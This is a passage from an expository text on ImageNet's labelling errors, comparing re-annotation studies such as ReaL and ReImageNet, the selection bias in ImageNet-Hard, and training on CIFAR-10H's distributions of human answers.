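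ImageNet's makers had independent checkers review a large sample of the labels, and the checkers judged 99.7 per cent of them correct. Russakovsky and colleagues also went through 1,500 of the contest's test pictures and found five errors. However, if the checkers applied the same standard as the workers, they would have accepted "mouse" as a correct label for the desk photograph.

### What people choose when they see the alternatives

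Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, studied what difference the form of the question made. They took 10,000 pictures from ImageNet's validation set, ten from each class. (This is a set of 50,000 pictures that researchers hold back from training to test their models. The organisers gathered it by the same method as the training pictures.)

Annotators cannot keep 1,000 classes in mind, so the team first made a shortlist for each picture by combining the recorded label with the top five predictions from each of ten classifiers. This gave about 14 possible labels per picture. For each label separately, the team asked up to nine annotators the original question of whether the picture contained an object of that class. In a second stage, another group saw, side by side, the labels with strong support from the first stage. They picked one label for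 every distinct object in the picture and said which object was the main one. The team skipped this stage for pictures whose recorded label clearly had the most support in the first, which left 6,761 pictures for the second.

In the first stage, annotators gave some other label at least as many votes as the recorded one for nearly 40 per cent of the pictures. Even for pictures of a single object, they sometimes confirmed as many as ten different classes. This was partly because they lacked expertise, as few people can tell apart the 24 breeds of terrier in ImageNet. But annotators chose far fewer labels when they saw the options together, so the way the question was asked also contributed.

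Asking people to confirm a proposed class is a leading question. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compares answers given with and without a proposed class, and finds that a proposal makes people more likely to choose that class in some datasets, such as one of kitchen objects. The effect is weak or absent in KITTI, a dataset for research on self-driving cars. A proposal probably matters most where the classes are easy to confuse, as many of ImageNet's are.

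Tsipras and colleagues also found that 2,156 of the 10,000 pictures, more than a fifth, contained objects from at least two ImageNet classes. In 650 of these, most annotators said that the main object was something other than the recorded label. Other estimates of the share of pictures with objects from more than one class vary with how thoroughly the annotators search. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) puts it at 15 to 21 per cent, while Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) put it at a third in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*.

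### The helmet and the uniform

A classifier that had learned to name the main object would fail to predict the recorded label on most of those 650 pictures. The models Tsipras and colleagues tested predicted the recorded label much more often than if they had picked an object in the picture at random.

One ImageNet class is "pickelhaube", the spiked helmet of the old German army. Someone wearing one is usually also wearing a uniform, and "military uniform" is another class. Annotators agreed that the helmet was there but tended to name the uniform as the main object, while the models predicted "pickelhaube".

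The loss explains why, since a network minimises it by matching the chance of each recorded label. ImageNet's procedure makes it possible to write that chance down. For pictures of a given kind, let s_k be the number that the search for class k returned, and v_k the share of these that the workers accepted. The chance that such a picture has label k is then

q_k = s_k v_k / Σ_j s_j v_j

Suppose that the search for "pickelhaube" returned 800 pictures showing both the helmet and a uniform, while the search for "military uniform" returned only 40, because most soldiers in photographs wear something else on their heads. Workers asked about the helmet would accept nearly all of the 800, and workers asked about the uniform would accept nearly all of the 40. Both acceptance rates, v, are therefore close to 1 and cancel out. A picture showing both objects has an 800/840, or about 95 per cent, chance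 of being labelled "pickelhaube", so the network's best output is to give that label a probability of 95 per cent, however small the helmet looks.

The workers did not choose between the two classes, so their judgement did not affect which of the two labels a picture received. The network therefore learned which search was more likely to have returned the picture. Tsipras and colleagues warn that what the network learned may not work outside ImageNet. An army museum, for example, might file the same photographs under uniforms.

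"Pickelhaube" is arguably the more informative answer, and a person writing a caption might well mention the helmet first. A person asked for the main object could name that instead, whereas the classifier gives the same answer whichever of the two its user wants.

The models' accuracy was more than ten percentage points lower on pictures with several objects, but this gap almost disappeared when Tsipras and colleagues accepted the label of any object in the picture. The models could evidently recognise the objects, and were marked wrong mainly for naming a different object from the labelled one.

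### A guesser who knows every valid label

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) measured the same tendency class by class in *Are we done with ImageNet?*. They needed every valid label for each picture, so they set out to relabel the entire validation set and called the result ReaL, short for "reassessed labels".

Like Tsipras and colleagues, they used classifiers to suggest labels. They began with 19 and kept six, whose suggestions covered 97 per cent of the labels that five computer vision experts had given to a sample of 256 pictures. When all the models agreed with the original label, the team kept it without consulting annotators, which settled 25,111 of the 50,000 pictures. For each remaining picture, five annotators saw up to eight labels at once and answered yes, no or maybe to each. The team then combined their answers using a statistical method that estimates each annotator's reliability.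 For pictures originally labelled as animals, they treated the original label as a sixth annotator's answer, because amateurs often misidentify animals. The procedure produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures, and the team discarded the 3,163 pictures left with none.

They then imagined a guesser who knows all the valid labels of a picture and picks one at random. On a picture with m valid labels, the guesser matches the recorded one with probability 1/m. If the recorded label were also a random choice among the valid ones, no classifier could do better on average than this guesser. The comparison excludes pictures whose original label the new annotators had rejected, so outright labeling errors don't affect it.

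| Class | Often in the same picture | Guesser | VGG16 | Assemble-ResNet152 | Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| desktop computer | monitor (87%), keyboard (78%) | 29.9% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| convertible | car wheel (40%), grille (17%) | 73.0% | 78.6% | 95.2% | 97.6% |
| muzzle | German shepherd (5%), holster (5%) | 73.8% | 55.0% | 90.0% | 100.0% |
| cucumber | zucchini (20%), bell pepper (9%) | 74.2% | 70.5% | 88.6% | 93.2% |
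| swing | chain (12%), sweatshirt (2%) | 87.5% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 100.0% |

Noisy Student and Assemble-ResNet152 were among the leading models of the time, and VGG16 was older. The guesser has a large advantage because it never names something that isn't in the picture. VGG16 makes enough ordinary mistakes to fall behind the guesser on three of the five classes. The two newer models beat the guesser on all five, and by 41 points on "desktop computer". A class has at most 50 validation pictures, so luck could easily move the guesser's score by six or seven points, but not by 41.

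If a photograph shows a desktop computer, a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all four labels are equally correct, and knowing what the words mean does not help anyone tell which one the dataset recorded. A model that picks the recorded label 71 per cent of the time must be using something in the picture that correlates with that label. The recorded label depends on the search that found the photograph.

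### Preference, size and framing

A high score in a single class could come from a model always choosing that label. Suppose that 100 pictures all show both a desk and a keyboard, and that half are labelled "desk" and half "keyboard". A model that always answers "desk" scores 100 per cent on the desk class and zero on the keyboard class, while one that guesses at random between the two scores about 50 per cent on each. The first model has learned nothing about which pictures were given which label, so its desk score alone is misleading.

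Beyer and colleagues can largely rule this out because they compared all 253 classes on which the guesser scored below 90 per cent, excluding animals that are hard to tell apart. They sorted the class scores of each model, and of the guesser, from worst to best. A model with fixed preferences would do better than the guesser at one end of the range and worse at the other, but the best models were ahead across the whole range. Their real lead is probably larger, because the 25,111 unchecked pictures have one label each even if they show several objects, which raises the guesser's score.

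Object size is a more serious rival explanation. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, the labelled object takes up 35.8 per cent of the picture in an average class. If the computer is the largest object in pictures labelled "desktop computer", a model that names the largest object would beat the guesser even if it had learned nothing about searches. This may well account for some of the gap, but it does not fit the 650 pictures in which people considered another object the main one and models still favoured the recorded label. The main object need not be the largest, but a helmet is smaller than the uniform below it. Volkov and colleagues also report that the recorded label often does not belong to the visually dominant object.

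Framing is harder to dismiss. Someone selling a desktop computer will probably photograph the whole machine, while someone selling a monitor will move in closer. If search engines return different framings for different words, a network could use framing as one clue to the search term. Neither research group varied the framing while keeping the objects the same, so nobody knows how much of the 71 per cent depends on it. Framing would count against Beyer and colleagues' reading only if people also used it to decide what a photograph was of. In that case the four labels would not be equally good answers, and a model that ranked one above the others would be closer to human judgement than the guesser is.

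Pictures that do not contain the labelled object avoid both problems, because an absent object has no size or framing. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, relabelled the pictures in 625 classes and found 2,972 that showed some ImageNet object but not the recorded one. A calculation from their accuracy figures shows that EVA-02, the most accurate model on the original labels, still gave the recorded label for about 61 per cent of these pictures, although it had not been trained on them.

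Part of that figure is unrelated to learning ImageNet's labels. The same calculation gives about 48 per cent for the largest version of SigLIP 2, which learned from pictures paired with text. Many of the rejected labels must therefore be natural mistakes, or not mistakes at all. The annotators changed their minds about many of the disputed pictures on a second viewing. The 13-point difference between the models is a better guide to what EVA-02 learned from ImageNet's labels, though the models also differ in other ways.

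### Classes that differ only in name

Some pairs of ImageNet classes have no difference for a network to learn, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", "laptop" and "notebook", and "missile" and "projectile, missile". Beyer and colleagues regard such pairs as essentially duplicates. The organisers' rule that no class may be a subcategory of another does not exclude them, because WordNet lists the two classes in each pair as separate concepts at the same level.

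The workers could not correct this because those checking laptops never saw the class "notebook". Tsipras and colleagues found that the links for the two classes overlapped, so workers may have read the same article about both. Workers would accept a photograph of a portable computer under either name, so both values of v are again close to 1. The label then depends entirely on which search returned the photograph. If the two searches returned the same kinds of pictures in equal numbers, the best output is 0.5 for each class, and even a perfect network would be marked wrong on half of them.

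Tsipras and colleagues found that, for several of the class pairs that annotators confused, every model they examined did little better than chance at telling the two apart. Accuracy on these pairs had barely improved from one generation of models to the next. ReaL removes the problem by accepting both labels.

Models did well on other pairs that annotators confused. Tsipras and colleagues think the image searches for the two names returned sets of pictures that overlapped little, which made the labels consistent even though the annotators could not tell the classes apart. If so, the network learned a boundary set by search results. That boundary could also be a real one that amateurs cannot see, such as the difference between two breeds of terrier, in which case the search results reflected the knowledge of whoever captioned the photographs. Beyer and colleagues counted the original animal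 labels as votes for a similar reason, since those labels drew indirectly on experts' websites.

### Better than the labels they learned from

ReaL can also mark the original labels. Beyer and colleagues count an answer as correct if it is any of a picture's new labels.

| Source of the answer | Matches the original label | Matches a ReaL label |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.36% | 62.88% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.10% | 82.94% |
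| Original ImageNet labels | 100% | 90.02% |
| BiT-L | 87.55% | 90.54% |
| Noisy Student | 88.38% | 90.55% |
| Three best models combined | 89.03% | 91.20% |

By 2020, the best models predicted people's fresh judgements slightly better than the original labels did. The gap of half a percentage point is only about 250 pictures, but the test favoured the original labels. They automatically scored 100 per cent on the 25,111 unchecked pictures and matched the new judgements on only about 78 per cent of the rest. They also counted as an extra vote on pictures of animals. BiT-L had an advantage too, because it was one of the six models that suggested labels, but Noisy Student did just as well without being one of them.

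The lead depends on who relabels the images. With the labels that Volkov and colleagues collected, EVA-02 scores 91.4 per cent, and their counts imply the same figure for the original labels.

A model can reproduce the quirks of a labelling procedure and still agree with people better than the procedure's own labels do, because the two results come mostly from different pictures. When a photograph shows a desktop computer among other things, "desktop computer" is a valid answer. ReaL counts it as correct whether the model chose it at random or had learned which search returns such scenes, so learning the procedure doesn't lower the model's score on these pictures.

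The model can be right where the label is wrong if the error is isolated. In one of Beyer and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a feather boa is labeled "quill". A worker who was looking for quills and had never heard of the class "feather boa" might easily accept it. But most feather boas in the training set probably have the right label, because most came from searches for feather boas, so the network will tend to predict "feather boa" for this picture too. The correct labels outweigh a single error like this one, but not a preference for "pickelhaube" repeated across hundreds of pictures.

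Beyer and colleagues also found signs that more of the progress in newer models came from fitting the quirks of the original labels. Each extra point of accuracy on those labels came with 0.86 of a point on ReaL among the less accurate half of their models, but only 0.51 among the more accurate half. The smaller gain is consistent with models getting better at predicting which of several valid answers was recorded as the label, though scores can also level off because the ReaL labels contain errors.

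A network may start to fit individual labelling errors when it trains for longer. When Beyer and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 90 passes through the original data, it scored 82.5 per cent on ReaL, but after 900 passes it scored 81.6. They then had BiT-L predict the label of every training picture, using versions of the model that had not trained on that picture, and removed the roughly 10 per cent of pictures where the prediction disagreed with the original label. On the remaining pictures, the longer training raised ReaL accuracy from 82.8 to 83.3 per cent. Accuracy reached 84.1 per cent when they also changed the loss so that the network answered a separate yes-or-no question for each class, as the Mechanical Turk workers had done.

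## Re-annotating ImageNet: what counts as a wrong label

Published estimates of how many labels are wrong in ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures range from about 6 per cent to about 20. The studies differed in how closely the pictures were examined and in what counted as an error.

### Letting a network choose what to check

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a ResNet-50 and a method called confident learning to find suspicious labels without checking every picture by hand. The method first uses the network's probabilities to estimate how often pictures of one class are labelled as another, which gives an expected number of errors. For each picture, it then subtracts the highest probability of any other class from the probability of the recorded class. It flags the pictures with the lowest results.

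Five Mechanical Turk workers reviewed each of the 5,440 validation images suspected of having a wrong label. They could choose the recorded label, the network's alternative, both or neither. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers chose it alone, which made 2,916 errors, or 5.8 per cent of the validation set. For 597 of these, most workers chose "both". One of them shows a mantis and a fence and is labelled "mantis", which is an error only if a label has to cover everything in the picture.

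This search misses any wrong label that the network does not flag. To see what it had missed, experts reviewed nearly 2,000 pictures, spending 67 seconds on each label compared with the workers' five. They rejected 16 per cent of the labels that the network had not flagged, and Northcutt and colleagues raised their estimate for the whole set to about 20 per cent. But in more than half of these extra errors, the picture again showed the recorded class together with another. If we count only pictures where the recorded class is absent, the experts' figures imply an error rate of about 9 per cent.

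Northcutt and colleagues also tested 34 trained models on the pictures where most workers had preferred the network's alternative to the original label. NASNet, a large network, came first at predicting the original labels and 29th at predicting the corrected ones. The much smaller ResNet-18 came last on the original labels and first on the corrected ones. Larger networks may learn systematic label errors more closely, but the test was biased towards such a reversal. No answer can match both labels, so a model that does well on one must do badly on the other. A ResNet-50 had also proposed every corrected label, which favours closely related networks such as ResNet-18. The paper leaves open whether the larger networks had learned errors from the training set or their designers had tuned them to the validation labels.

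In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) tested a network with three billion weights on 20,000 validation pictures for which an earlier team had recorded every valid label it could find. The network still made 676 apparent mistakes. A panel of five people reviewed them all and discussed the ones they disagreed on. They concluded that about 44 per cent were not clear mistakes, because the network's answer was acceptable or the recorded label was doubtful. Of the remaining 378, about 40 per cent were errors that would be obvious to anyone who knew the classes, such as taking pieces of dough for a jigsaw puzzle.

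In one case, the network had answered "taxi" for a yellow car with no sign on it. The panel settled the case by identifying the city from a bridge in the background and finding that taxis there were the same model with the same style of number plate. In another, the network had answered "bagel" for an unbaked bagel labelled "dough", and more research could not settle whether that was a mistake.

Both projects relied on a model disagreeing with the label to find errors. Vasudevan and colleagues point out that they would never have reviewed a wrong label that all their models repeated. This method is therefore most likely to miss systematic errors that networks have learned, and finding those requires people to look at every picture.

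### Seven people and 50,000 pictures

Volkov and colleagues re-annotated the whole ImageNet validation set and called the result ReImageNet. They trained seven annotators, aged 16 to 50. None specialized in labelling wildlife, though some knew a lot about dogs, cars or geology. The team divided the 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related classes so that, unlike the original workers, an annotator working on one kind of terrier also had the other kinds in mind.

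Before labelling anything, an annotator looked through the pictures in each class, consulted reference works and wrote a working definition in a shared table. Annotators then drew a box around every object that stood out on first viewing and gave it one or more classes. A program proposed some of the boxes, and beside each picture the annotators saw the 20 classes ranked most likely by OpenCLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures.

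| What the annotators found | Pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One class, the recorded one | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Several classes, including the recorded one | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| One class, but not the recorded one | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several classes, none of them the recorded one | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No ImageNet class at all | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The last three rows add up to about 12 per cent, which is ReImageNet's figure for wrong labels. ReImageNet counts the label on the mantis by the fence as correct. In the full set, 33.3 per cent of the pictures have several valid labels, so a single class number is both right and complete for only 57 per cent.

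### The bridge, the snake and the toy gun

One photograph in the validation set shows a suspension bridge beside a cliff, with the label "pier". Anyone who knows the two words can correct this mistake by looking again, but it may not be random. A pier is also a pillar that supports a bridge, so a search for the word could easily return pictures of bridges. In their study of multimodal models, which take in both pictures and text, Kisel and colleagues show a different suspension bridge whose label was correct. EVA-02 and two other networks trained on ImageNet all called it a pier. One picture proves little, but we would expect this result if the training set contained the same mistake many times.

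Another photograph is labeled "Saharan horned viper" but shows a sidewinder, an American rattlesnake. The two snakes evolved separately to look almost the same, so an amateur could study the picture closely and still miss the error. Volkov and colleagues settled the question by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Correcting the label required expertise that asking more amateurs would not have supplied.

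Without expert annotators, a class can end up with few correct labels. For *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) had an expert relabel the validation pictures of four animals in the weasel family. The original label was correct for 68 per cent of the pictures labelled "mink", 44 per cent of those labelled "weasel", 32 per cent for "polecat" and 2 per cent for "black-footed ferret". The rest include pictures on which even the expert could not decide, among them 30 per cent of all those labelled "mink".

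A second look or an expert opinion can't settle whether a toy gun is a gun, because nobody has decided what the class should include. Reflections raised the same problem. In one picture of a barbershop, a television appears only in the mirror, and someone had to decide whether the picture contains a television. The team gave such objects their ordinary class and added a mark, "rendition" for toys, drawings and sculptures and "reflection" for objects seen in mirrors or water. A knitted cucumber, for example, has the classes "cucumber" and "wool" and the mark "rendition".

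This is Yudkowsky's question about the drawn smile, and the annotators didn't have to answer it because they marked renditions. Someone who wants only real guns can leave out the renditions. A class number alone can't record that a picture shows a rendition, and excluding renditions would have emptied some classes, such as "triceratops". On the 410 pictures with a rendition of a single class, EfficientNetV2, a network trained on ImageNet's labels, scored 9.8 points lower than on single-class pictures in general. EVA-02 scored 4.2 points lower and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 2.3 lower. The drops may only mean that toys are rarer in the training set than the things they imitate.

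An unsettled class definition can also be mistaken for a lack of expertise. Of the 50 validation pictures in the class "black-footed ferret", one shows that endangered wild species and 40 show domestic ferrets. When Kisel and colleagues used the expert's labels in their later study, they renamed the class "domestic ferret". This raised the number of correct labels from one to 40 but didn't change any picture's class number, so an ordinary classifier would have learned the same thing under either name.

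### Definitions written along the way

Volkov and colleagues could not write all the rules before labelling began, though they had expected to, having already published a long analysis of ImageNet's faults. They kept finding cases that the rules did not cover, both from questions in the annotators' group chat and from control sets, in which several annotators unknowingly labelled the same pictures. The team added marks, renamed classes and rewrote definitions during the labelling, then began a second round to bring the earlier labels into line.

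The instruction about which objects to label also changed. Annotators were first told to label everything visible, so they zoomed in and found socks and car wheels a few dozen pixels across, which they could identify only from the surroundings. The labels then depended on how hard each person searched, so the final rule covers only objects that stand out on first viewing.

Dictionary definitions were little help, because the images in many classes don't match them. WordNet defines "ear" as a spike of grain, but nearly all the pictures show corn on the cob. It defines "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires, but the class is full of sunglasses. The "tiger cat" class contains striped pet cats, South American wild cats and many tigers. *Flaws of ImageNet* also reports that every "canoe" image in the validation set shows a kayak, although most in the training set show canoes.

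In such cases the annotators preferred to change the name or definition of a class and keep its pictures. This is sensible if the aim is to keep using the dataset, but it means that they judged the old labels by a standard partly based on those labels. If they had kept to the dictionary definition of "ear", they would have had to reject almost the whole class. The 12 per cent therefore depends partly on how willing they were to rename classes.

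Annotators sometimes had to decide where a category's boundary lay while they were labelling. They already had a clear concept of "tennis ball", whose definition took one line, but they had no settled view on toy guns or tabby cats until a picture forced them to form one. They then recorded their decision in a shared table, which governed later labels. They did not invent the concept from nothing, since everyone could already tell a tiger from a pet. But because they were still settling the boundary, not every fault in the labels was a failure to apply an existing concept correctly. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that if a definition in the table is wrong, the error affects every picture of the class. A rule that prevents random disagreement can therefore produce a systematic mistake.

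Different teams draw these boundaries in different places. According to *Flaws of ImageNet*, at least two earlier projects had reviewed 57.2 per cent of the validation pictures, but all the reviewers gave identical labels to only 33 per cent of the validation set. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares ReImageNet with the ReaL labels from 2020. Excluding uncertain cases, it counts 11.1 per cent of the original labels as wrong according to ReImageNet and 15.7 per cent according to ReaL. The two agree on whether the original label is right for 86 per cent of pictures and disagree for the other 14 per cent. The share of labels that are wrong according to both is therefore (11.1 + 15.7 − 14) / 2, or about 6.4 per cent, which is less than half of the share that is wrong according to ReaL.

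Using models to check labels does not remove the disagreement. In *When VLMs Meet Image Classification*, Pang, Tan and colleagues (2025) combined four models that process pictures and text, an automatic error detector and the original labels in a weighted vote. The vote rejected 6,546 ImageNet labels, or 13 per cent, which is close to ReImageNet's total. Yet its results matched those of Northcutt's crowd workers on only 57 per cent of the pictures they had in common. Pang and colleagues suspect this is because the crowd workers were offered only two classes per picture.

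### Old errors or hard pictures?

Researchers can compare the two sets of labels to see what a model predicts for pictures whose old label was wrong. The table gives accuracy under the new labels for pictures that show a single class. GPT-5.4 gave free-text answers, and software matched each one to the nearest class name. The largest SigLIP 2 model learned from captioned pictures, and the last two models in the table learned from ImageNet's labels.

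| Model | All single-class pictures | Old label right | Old label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.9% | 80.9% | 46.1% |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.7% | 94.2% | 42.6% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 88.8% | 93.8% | 36.7% |
| EVA-02 | 91.5% | 96.9% | 35.6% |

EVA-02 scores almost 14 points higher than GPT-5.4 on all single-class pictures, but more than 10 points lower where the old label was wrong. A model that had learned only to predict the old labels would show an extreme form of this pattern, with 100 per cent in the third column and zero in the last. But every model scores low in the last column, including those that did not train on ImageNet's labels in the usual way. A picture that the original annotators mislabelled may just be difficult, for example because the object is small or the species looks like another.

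Accuracy alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it does not show which wrong answer a model gave. Kisel and colleagues replaced the labels of 2,972 pictures, and the answers on those pictures divide as follows.

| Model | A correct new label | The old, wrong label | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 38% | 24% |
| SigLIP 2 | 34% | 48% | 18% |
| EVA-02 | 28% | 61% | 11% |

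About five in six of EVA-02's wrong answers are the old label, and it makes fewer errors of other kinds than either of the other models. If the pictures were merely hard for it to classify, its wrong answers should have been spread over many classes.

Some of the old labels are natural mistakes, however, and GPT-4o makes many of them too. In a multiple-choice test on just 36 single-class pictures with a wrong old label, it chose the new label only 52 per cent of the time; the other options were the old label and two random classes. EVA-02 repeated the old label 23 percentage points more often than GPT-4o but only 13 points more often than SigLIP 2, so any estimate of what EVA-02 learned from ImageNet's labels depends heavily on the comparison model.

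Less accurate networks seem to repeat fewer of the labelling errors. Guo found that the median of 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet repeated the wrong label on about 47 per cent of mislabelled pictures. This fits Northcutt and colleagues' suggestion that stronger models reproduce systematic errors more closely, although Guo's count also includes pictures that belong to no ImageNet class.

### When a model helps the annotator

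ReImageNet's annotators saw label suggestions from OpenCLIP while they worked. In the second round, which was still under way when the results came out, they saw answers from multimodal models instead. The suggestions were optional and did not name the model, but Volkov and colleagues accept that they may have nudged annotators towards certain labels. This would favour models that tend to agree with those making the suggestions, and GPT-5.4 is more likely to have benefited than EVA-02.

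A small bias toward accepting suggested labels could erase GPT-5.4's lead over EVA-02. On the 2,763 single-class pictures whose old labels were judged wrong, GPT-5.4 was right about 1,274 times and EVA-02 about 983 times, a difference of 291. Suppose that on 146 of these pictures the old label was in fact right and EVA-02 gave it, but an annotator accepted a wrong suggestion that matched GPT-5.4's answer. Correcting those labels would lower GPT-5.4's count by 146 and raise EVA-02's by 146, a combined change of 292.

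Random mistakes by the annotators would have much less effect on the gap between the two models. If an annotator happens to reject a correct old label, both models usually lose credit for a right answer, because both are usually right on pictures with correct labels.

Kisel and colleagues tested how their annotators responded to suggestions. They sent all 2,972 disputed pictures back for a second look with four answers, in random order and with their sources hidden: GPT-4o's, SigLIP 2's, the original label and the annotators' own first correction. On about half of the pictures, GPT-4o had given a valid answer that differed from the correction. Among these, the annotators accepted GPT-4o's answer, alone or alongside their own, for 52.6 per cent of single-class pictures and 49.5 per cent of the others. The relabelling alone raised GPT-4o's measured accuracy on the disputed pictures from 34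 to 55 per cent.

Some of these changes are real improvements. The annotators completely abandoned their first correction on 50.6 per cent of the disputed single-class pictures, or about a quarter of all their single-class corrections. In those cases, people who had trained for the task had first replaced one wrong label with another. They also rejected GPT-4o's suggestions in many cases, so they were not just deferring to it. But the experiment had no group that took a second look without suggestions, so it is impossible to tell how many of the changes came from better evidence and how many from simply seeing a plausible answer.

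The pictures of the weasel family provide a partial check, because they were labelled by an expert, who should be harder to influence. On the 47 pictures where the expert's label differed from the old one, SigLIP 2 agreed with the expert 89 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 74 per cent, and EVA-02, the ImageNet-trained model, 57 per cent, again the lowest of the three. The sample is small, but it suggests that influence on the annotators does not fully explain EVA-02's poor results on mislabelled pictures.

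### A benchmark made of failures

Wrong labels are a bigger problem when researchers select pictures because models fail on them. ImageNet-Hard, a 2023 test set, contains pictures that CLIP, an early model trained on captioned pictures, could not classify in any of 324 enlarged crops. About half of them come from ImageNet. Guo matched 5,646 of these to their originals in the validation set and looked them up in ReImageNet. Of the 5,464 with a definite annotation, 32 per cent contained none of the classes that ImageNet-Hard accepts as an answer. The test set's makers had removed 2,280 pictures with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7 per cent of those remaining still had label errors.

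The reason is simple arithmetic. Let π be the share of wrong labels before selection, c the share of wrongly labelled pictures that pass it, and f the share of all pictures that pass. The share of wrong labels among the selected pictures is then

θ = πc / f

Guo selected the validation pictures for which none of the 66 ImageNet classifiers gave the recorded label. These made up only 3.8 per cent of the set, and 61 per cent of them had a wrong label, compared with 11.1 per cent of the whole set. The formula gives c = 0.61 × 3.8 / 11.1, so about 21 per cent of the wrongly labelled pictures were selected, compared with only about 1.7 per cent of the correctly labelled ones.

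For roughly a fifth of the wrong labels, none of the 66 networks gave the recorded class. These are mostly errors that the networks did not learn in training, and a search guided by models will find them easily. For the other four fifths, at least one network gave the same wrong answer as the dataset. Of all the pictures for which none of the networks gave the recorded class, only 11 per cent were suitable for a hard test, in that they had a correct label, showed a single class and received no valid answer from any network.

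Correcting the labels hardly changed the best model's score on ImageNet-Hard. On the pictures from ImageNet that contain one of ImageNet's classes, accuracy rose from 64.3 to 65.3 per cent when Guo counted an answer as correct only if ReImageNet's annotators had found that class in the picture. About a quarter of the answers previously marked wrong were now correct, but 13 per cent of those previously marked correct were now wrong, because the model and the old label had both named something that was not in the picture.

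## CIFAR-10H: what is lost when annotator disagreement becomes one label

The teams that re-annotated ImageNet mostly tried to settle disagreements between annotators by a vote, a discussion or a new definition. Researchers can also record the distribution of people's answers and train a network on it. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) did this for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, and called the resulting dataset CIFAR-10H.

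The CIFAR-10H team hired 2,571 workers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker sorted 200 pictures, 20 from each class, by clicking one of ten class names arranged around the picture. After every 20 pictures, the team showed one whose class was obvious to check the worker's attention, and it dropped 14 people who failed too many of these checks. That left 511,400 judgements, an average of 51 per picture. The team paid $1.50 per worker, or about $3,900 in total.

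About 30 per cent of the pictures account for most of the disagreement. The team chose CIFAR-10 partly because its photographs are so small that some are hard to identify. People make so few errors on sharp photographs with clearly separate classes that collecting 50 answers per picture would add little information.

### Thirty cats and twenty dogs

Suppose 50 people label a blurry picture, 30 as "cat" and 20 as "dog". Under *majority vote*, the picture gets the hard label "cat". *Label smoothing* starts from that hard label, takes a share α of the probability and divides it equally among all K classes, so "cat" has a target of 1 − α + α/K and every other class has α/K. The third option is to use the human answers as a soft label, with 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog".

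| Training target | cat | dog | each of the other eight classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Full spread of answers | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |

Majority vote gives this picture the same target as one that all 50 people call a cat. Label smoothing does too, because it always moves the same small amount of probability from cat to the other classes and divides it equally, with truck getting as much as dog. Only the full spread of answers shows that this picture is unclear and which class people confuse it with.

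Suppose the network already gives cat 0.6 and dog 0.4. With the full spread, the prediction matches the target, so the gradient is zero and the network doesn't change. With majority vote, the gradient is −0.4 for cat and 0.4 for dog, and training pushes the network towards certainty. With smoothing, the gradient is nearly the same, at −0.31 and 0.39. Raising α to 0.44 would lower the target for cat to 0.6, but it would also do this for every clear cat in the dataset, and the remaining 0.4 would be split among the nine other classes instead of all going to dog.

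Majority vote also depends on chance when there are few annotators. If 40 per cent of people would call the picture a dog, a majority of three randomly chosen annotators will label it "dog" about 35 per cent of the time.

### New pictures and deliberate attacks

Peterson and colleagues trained eight CNN architectures on the distributions of human labels and, for comparison, on the official hard labels. They trained on 9,000 of the 10,000 pictures at a time, holding out a different 1,000 in each of ten rounds. These pictures are CIFAR-10's usual test set, so they tested the networks on the 50,000 usual training pictures, and then on datasets increasingly different from CIFAR-10. The most different one included zebras, which counted as horses, and ibexes, which counted as deer.

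Training on the spread of annotators' labels instead of a single label raised accuracy from 83.5 to 84.5 per cent on the CIFAR-10 pictures and from 49.4 to 51.4 per cent on the most distant test set. The gains were small but appeared for every network design and test set. Loss fell by a much larger proportion, from 0.7 to 0.5 on the CIFAR-10 pictures and from 2.9 to 1.8 on the most distant set. Networks trained on the spreads were far less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

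The evidence on adversarial examples is weaker. The team took networks already trained on the 50,000 ordinary pictures and trained them further on either the spreads or the hard labels. Under a simple one-step attack, the spreads halved the average loss, from about 5.7 to 2.8. Accuracy improved for five designs, fell for two and stayed the same for one. Under a stronger attack that repeats the step many times, accuracy fell to 1 per cent with the spreads and to zero with the hard labels. The loss rose more slowly with the spreads, but a network with 1 per cent accuracy is not robust, even if it is only moderately confident in its errors.

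### Would any soft label do?

Any soft label discourages overconfidence, so the gains might not come from the use of people's answers. Peterson and colleagues tested several alternatives on their further-trained networks. One was *mixup*, which blends two pictures and their labels in the same proportions, so a blend of 70 per cent cat and 30 per cent truck has the target 0.7 cat and 0.3 truck. Another gave every cat picture the average distribution of people's answers for cats, which shows what people tend to confuse with cats but not which cat pictures are confusing. The table gives the loss (lower is better) for two of the eight network designs, measured against people's answers to pictures the network had not trained on and against the official labels of 2,000 newly collected photographs.

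| Further training | VGG, human answers | VGG, new photographs | ResNet variant, human answers | ResNet variant, new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Official hard labels | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Mixup | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Average spread for the class | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Each picture's own spread | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
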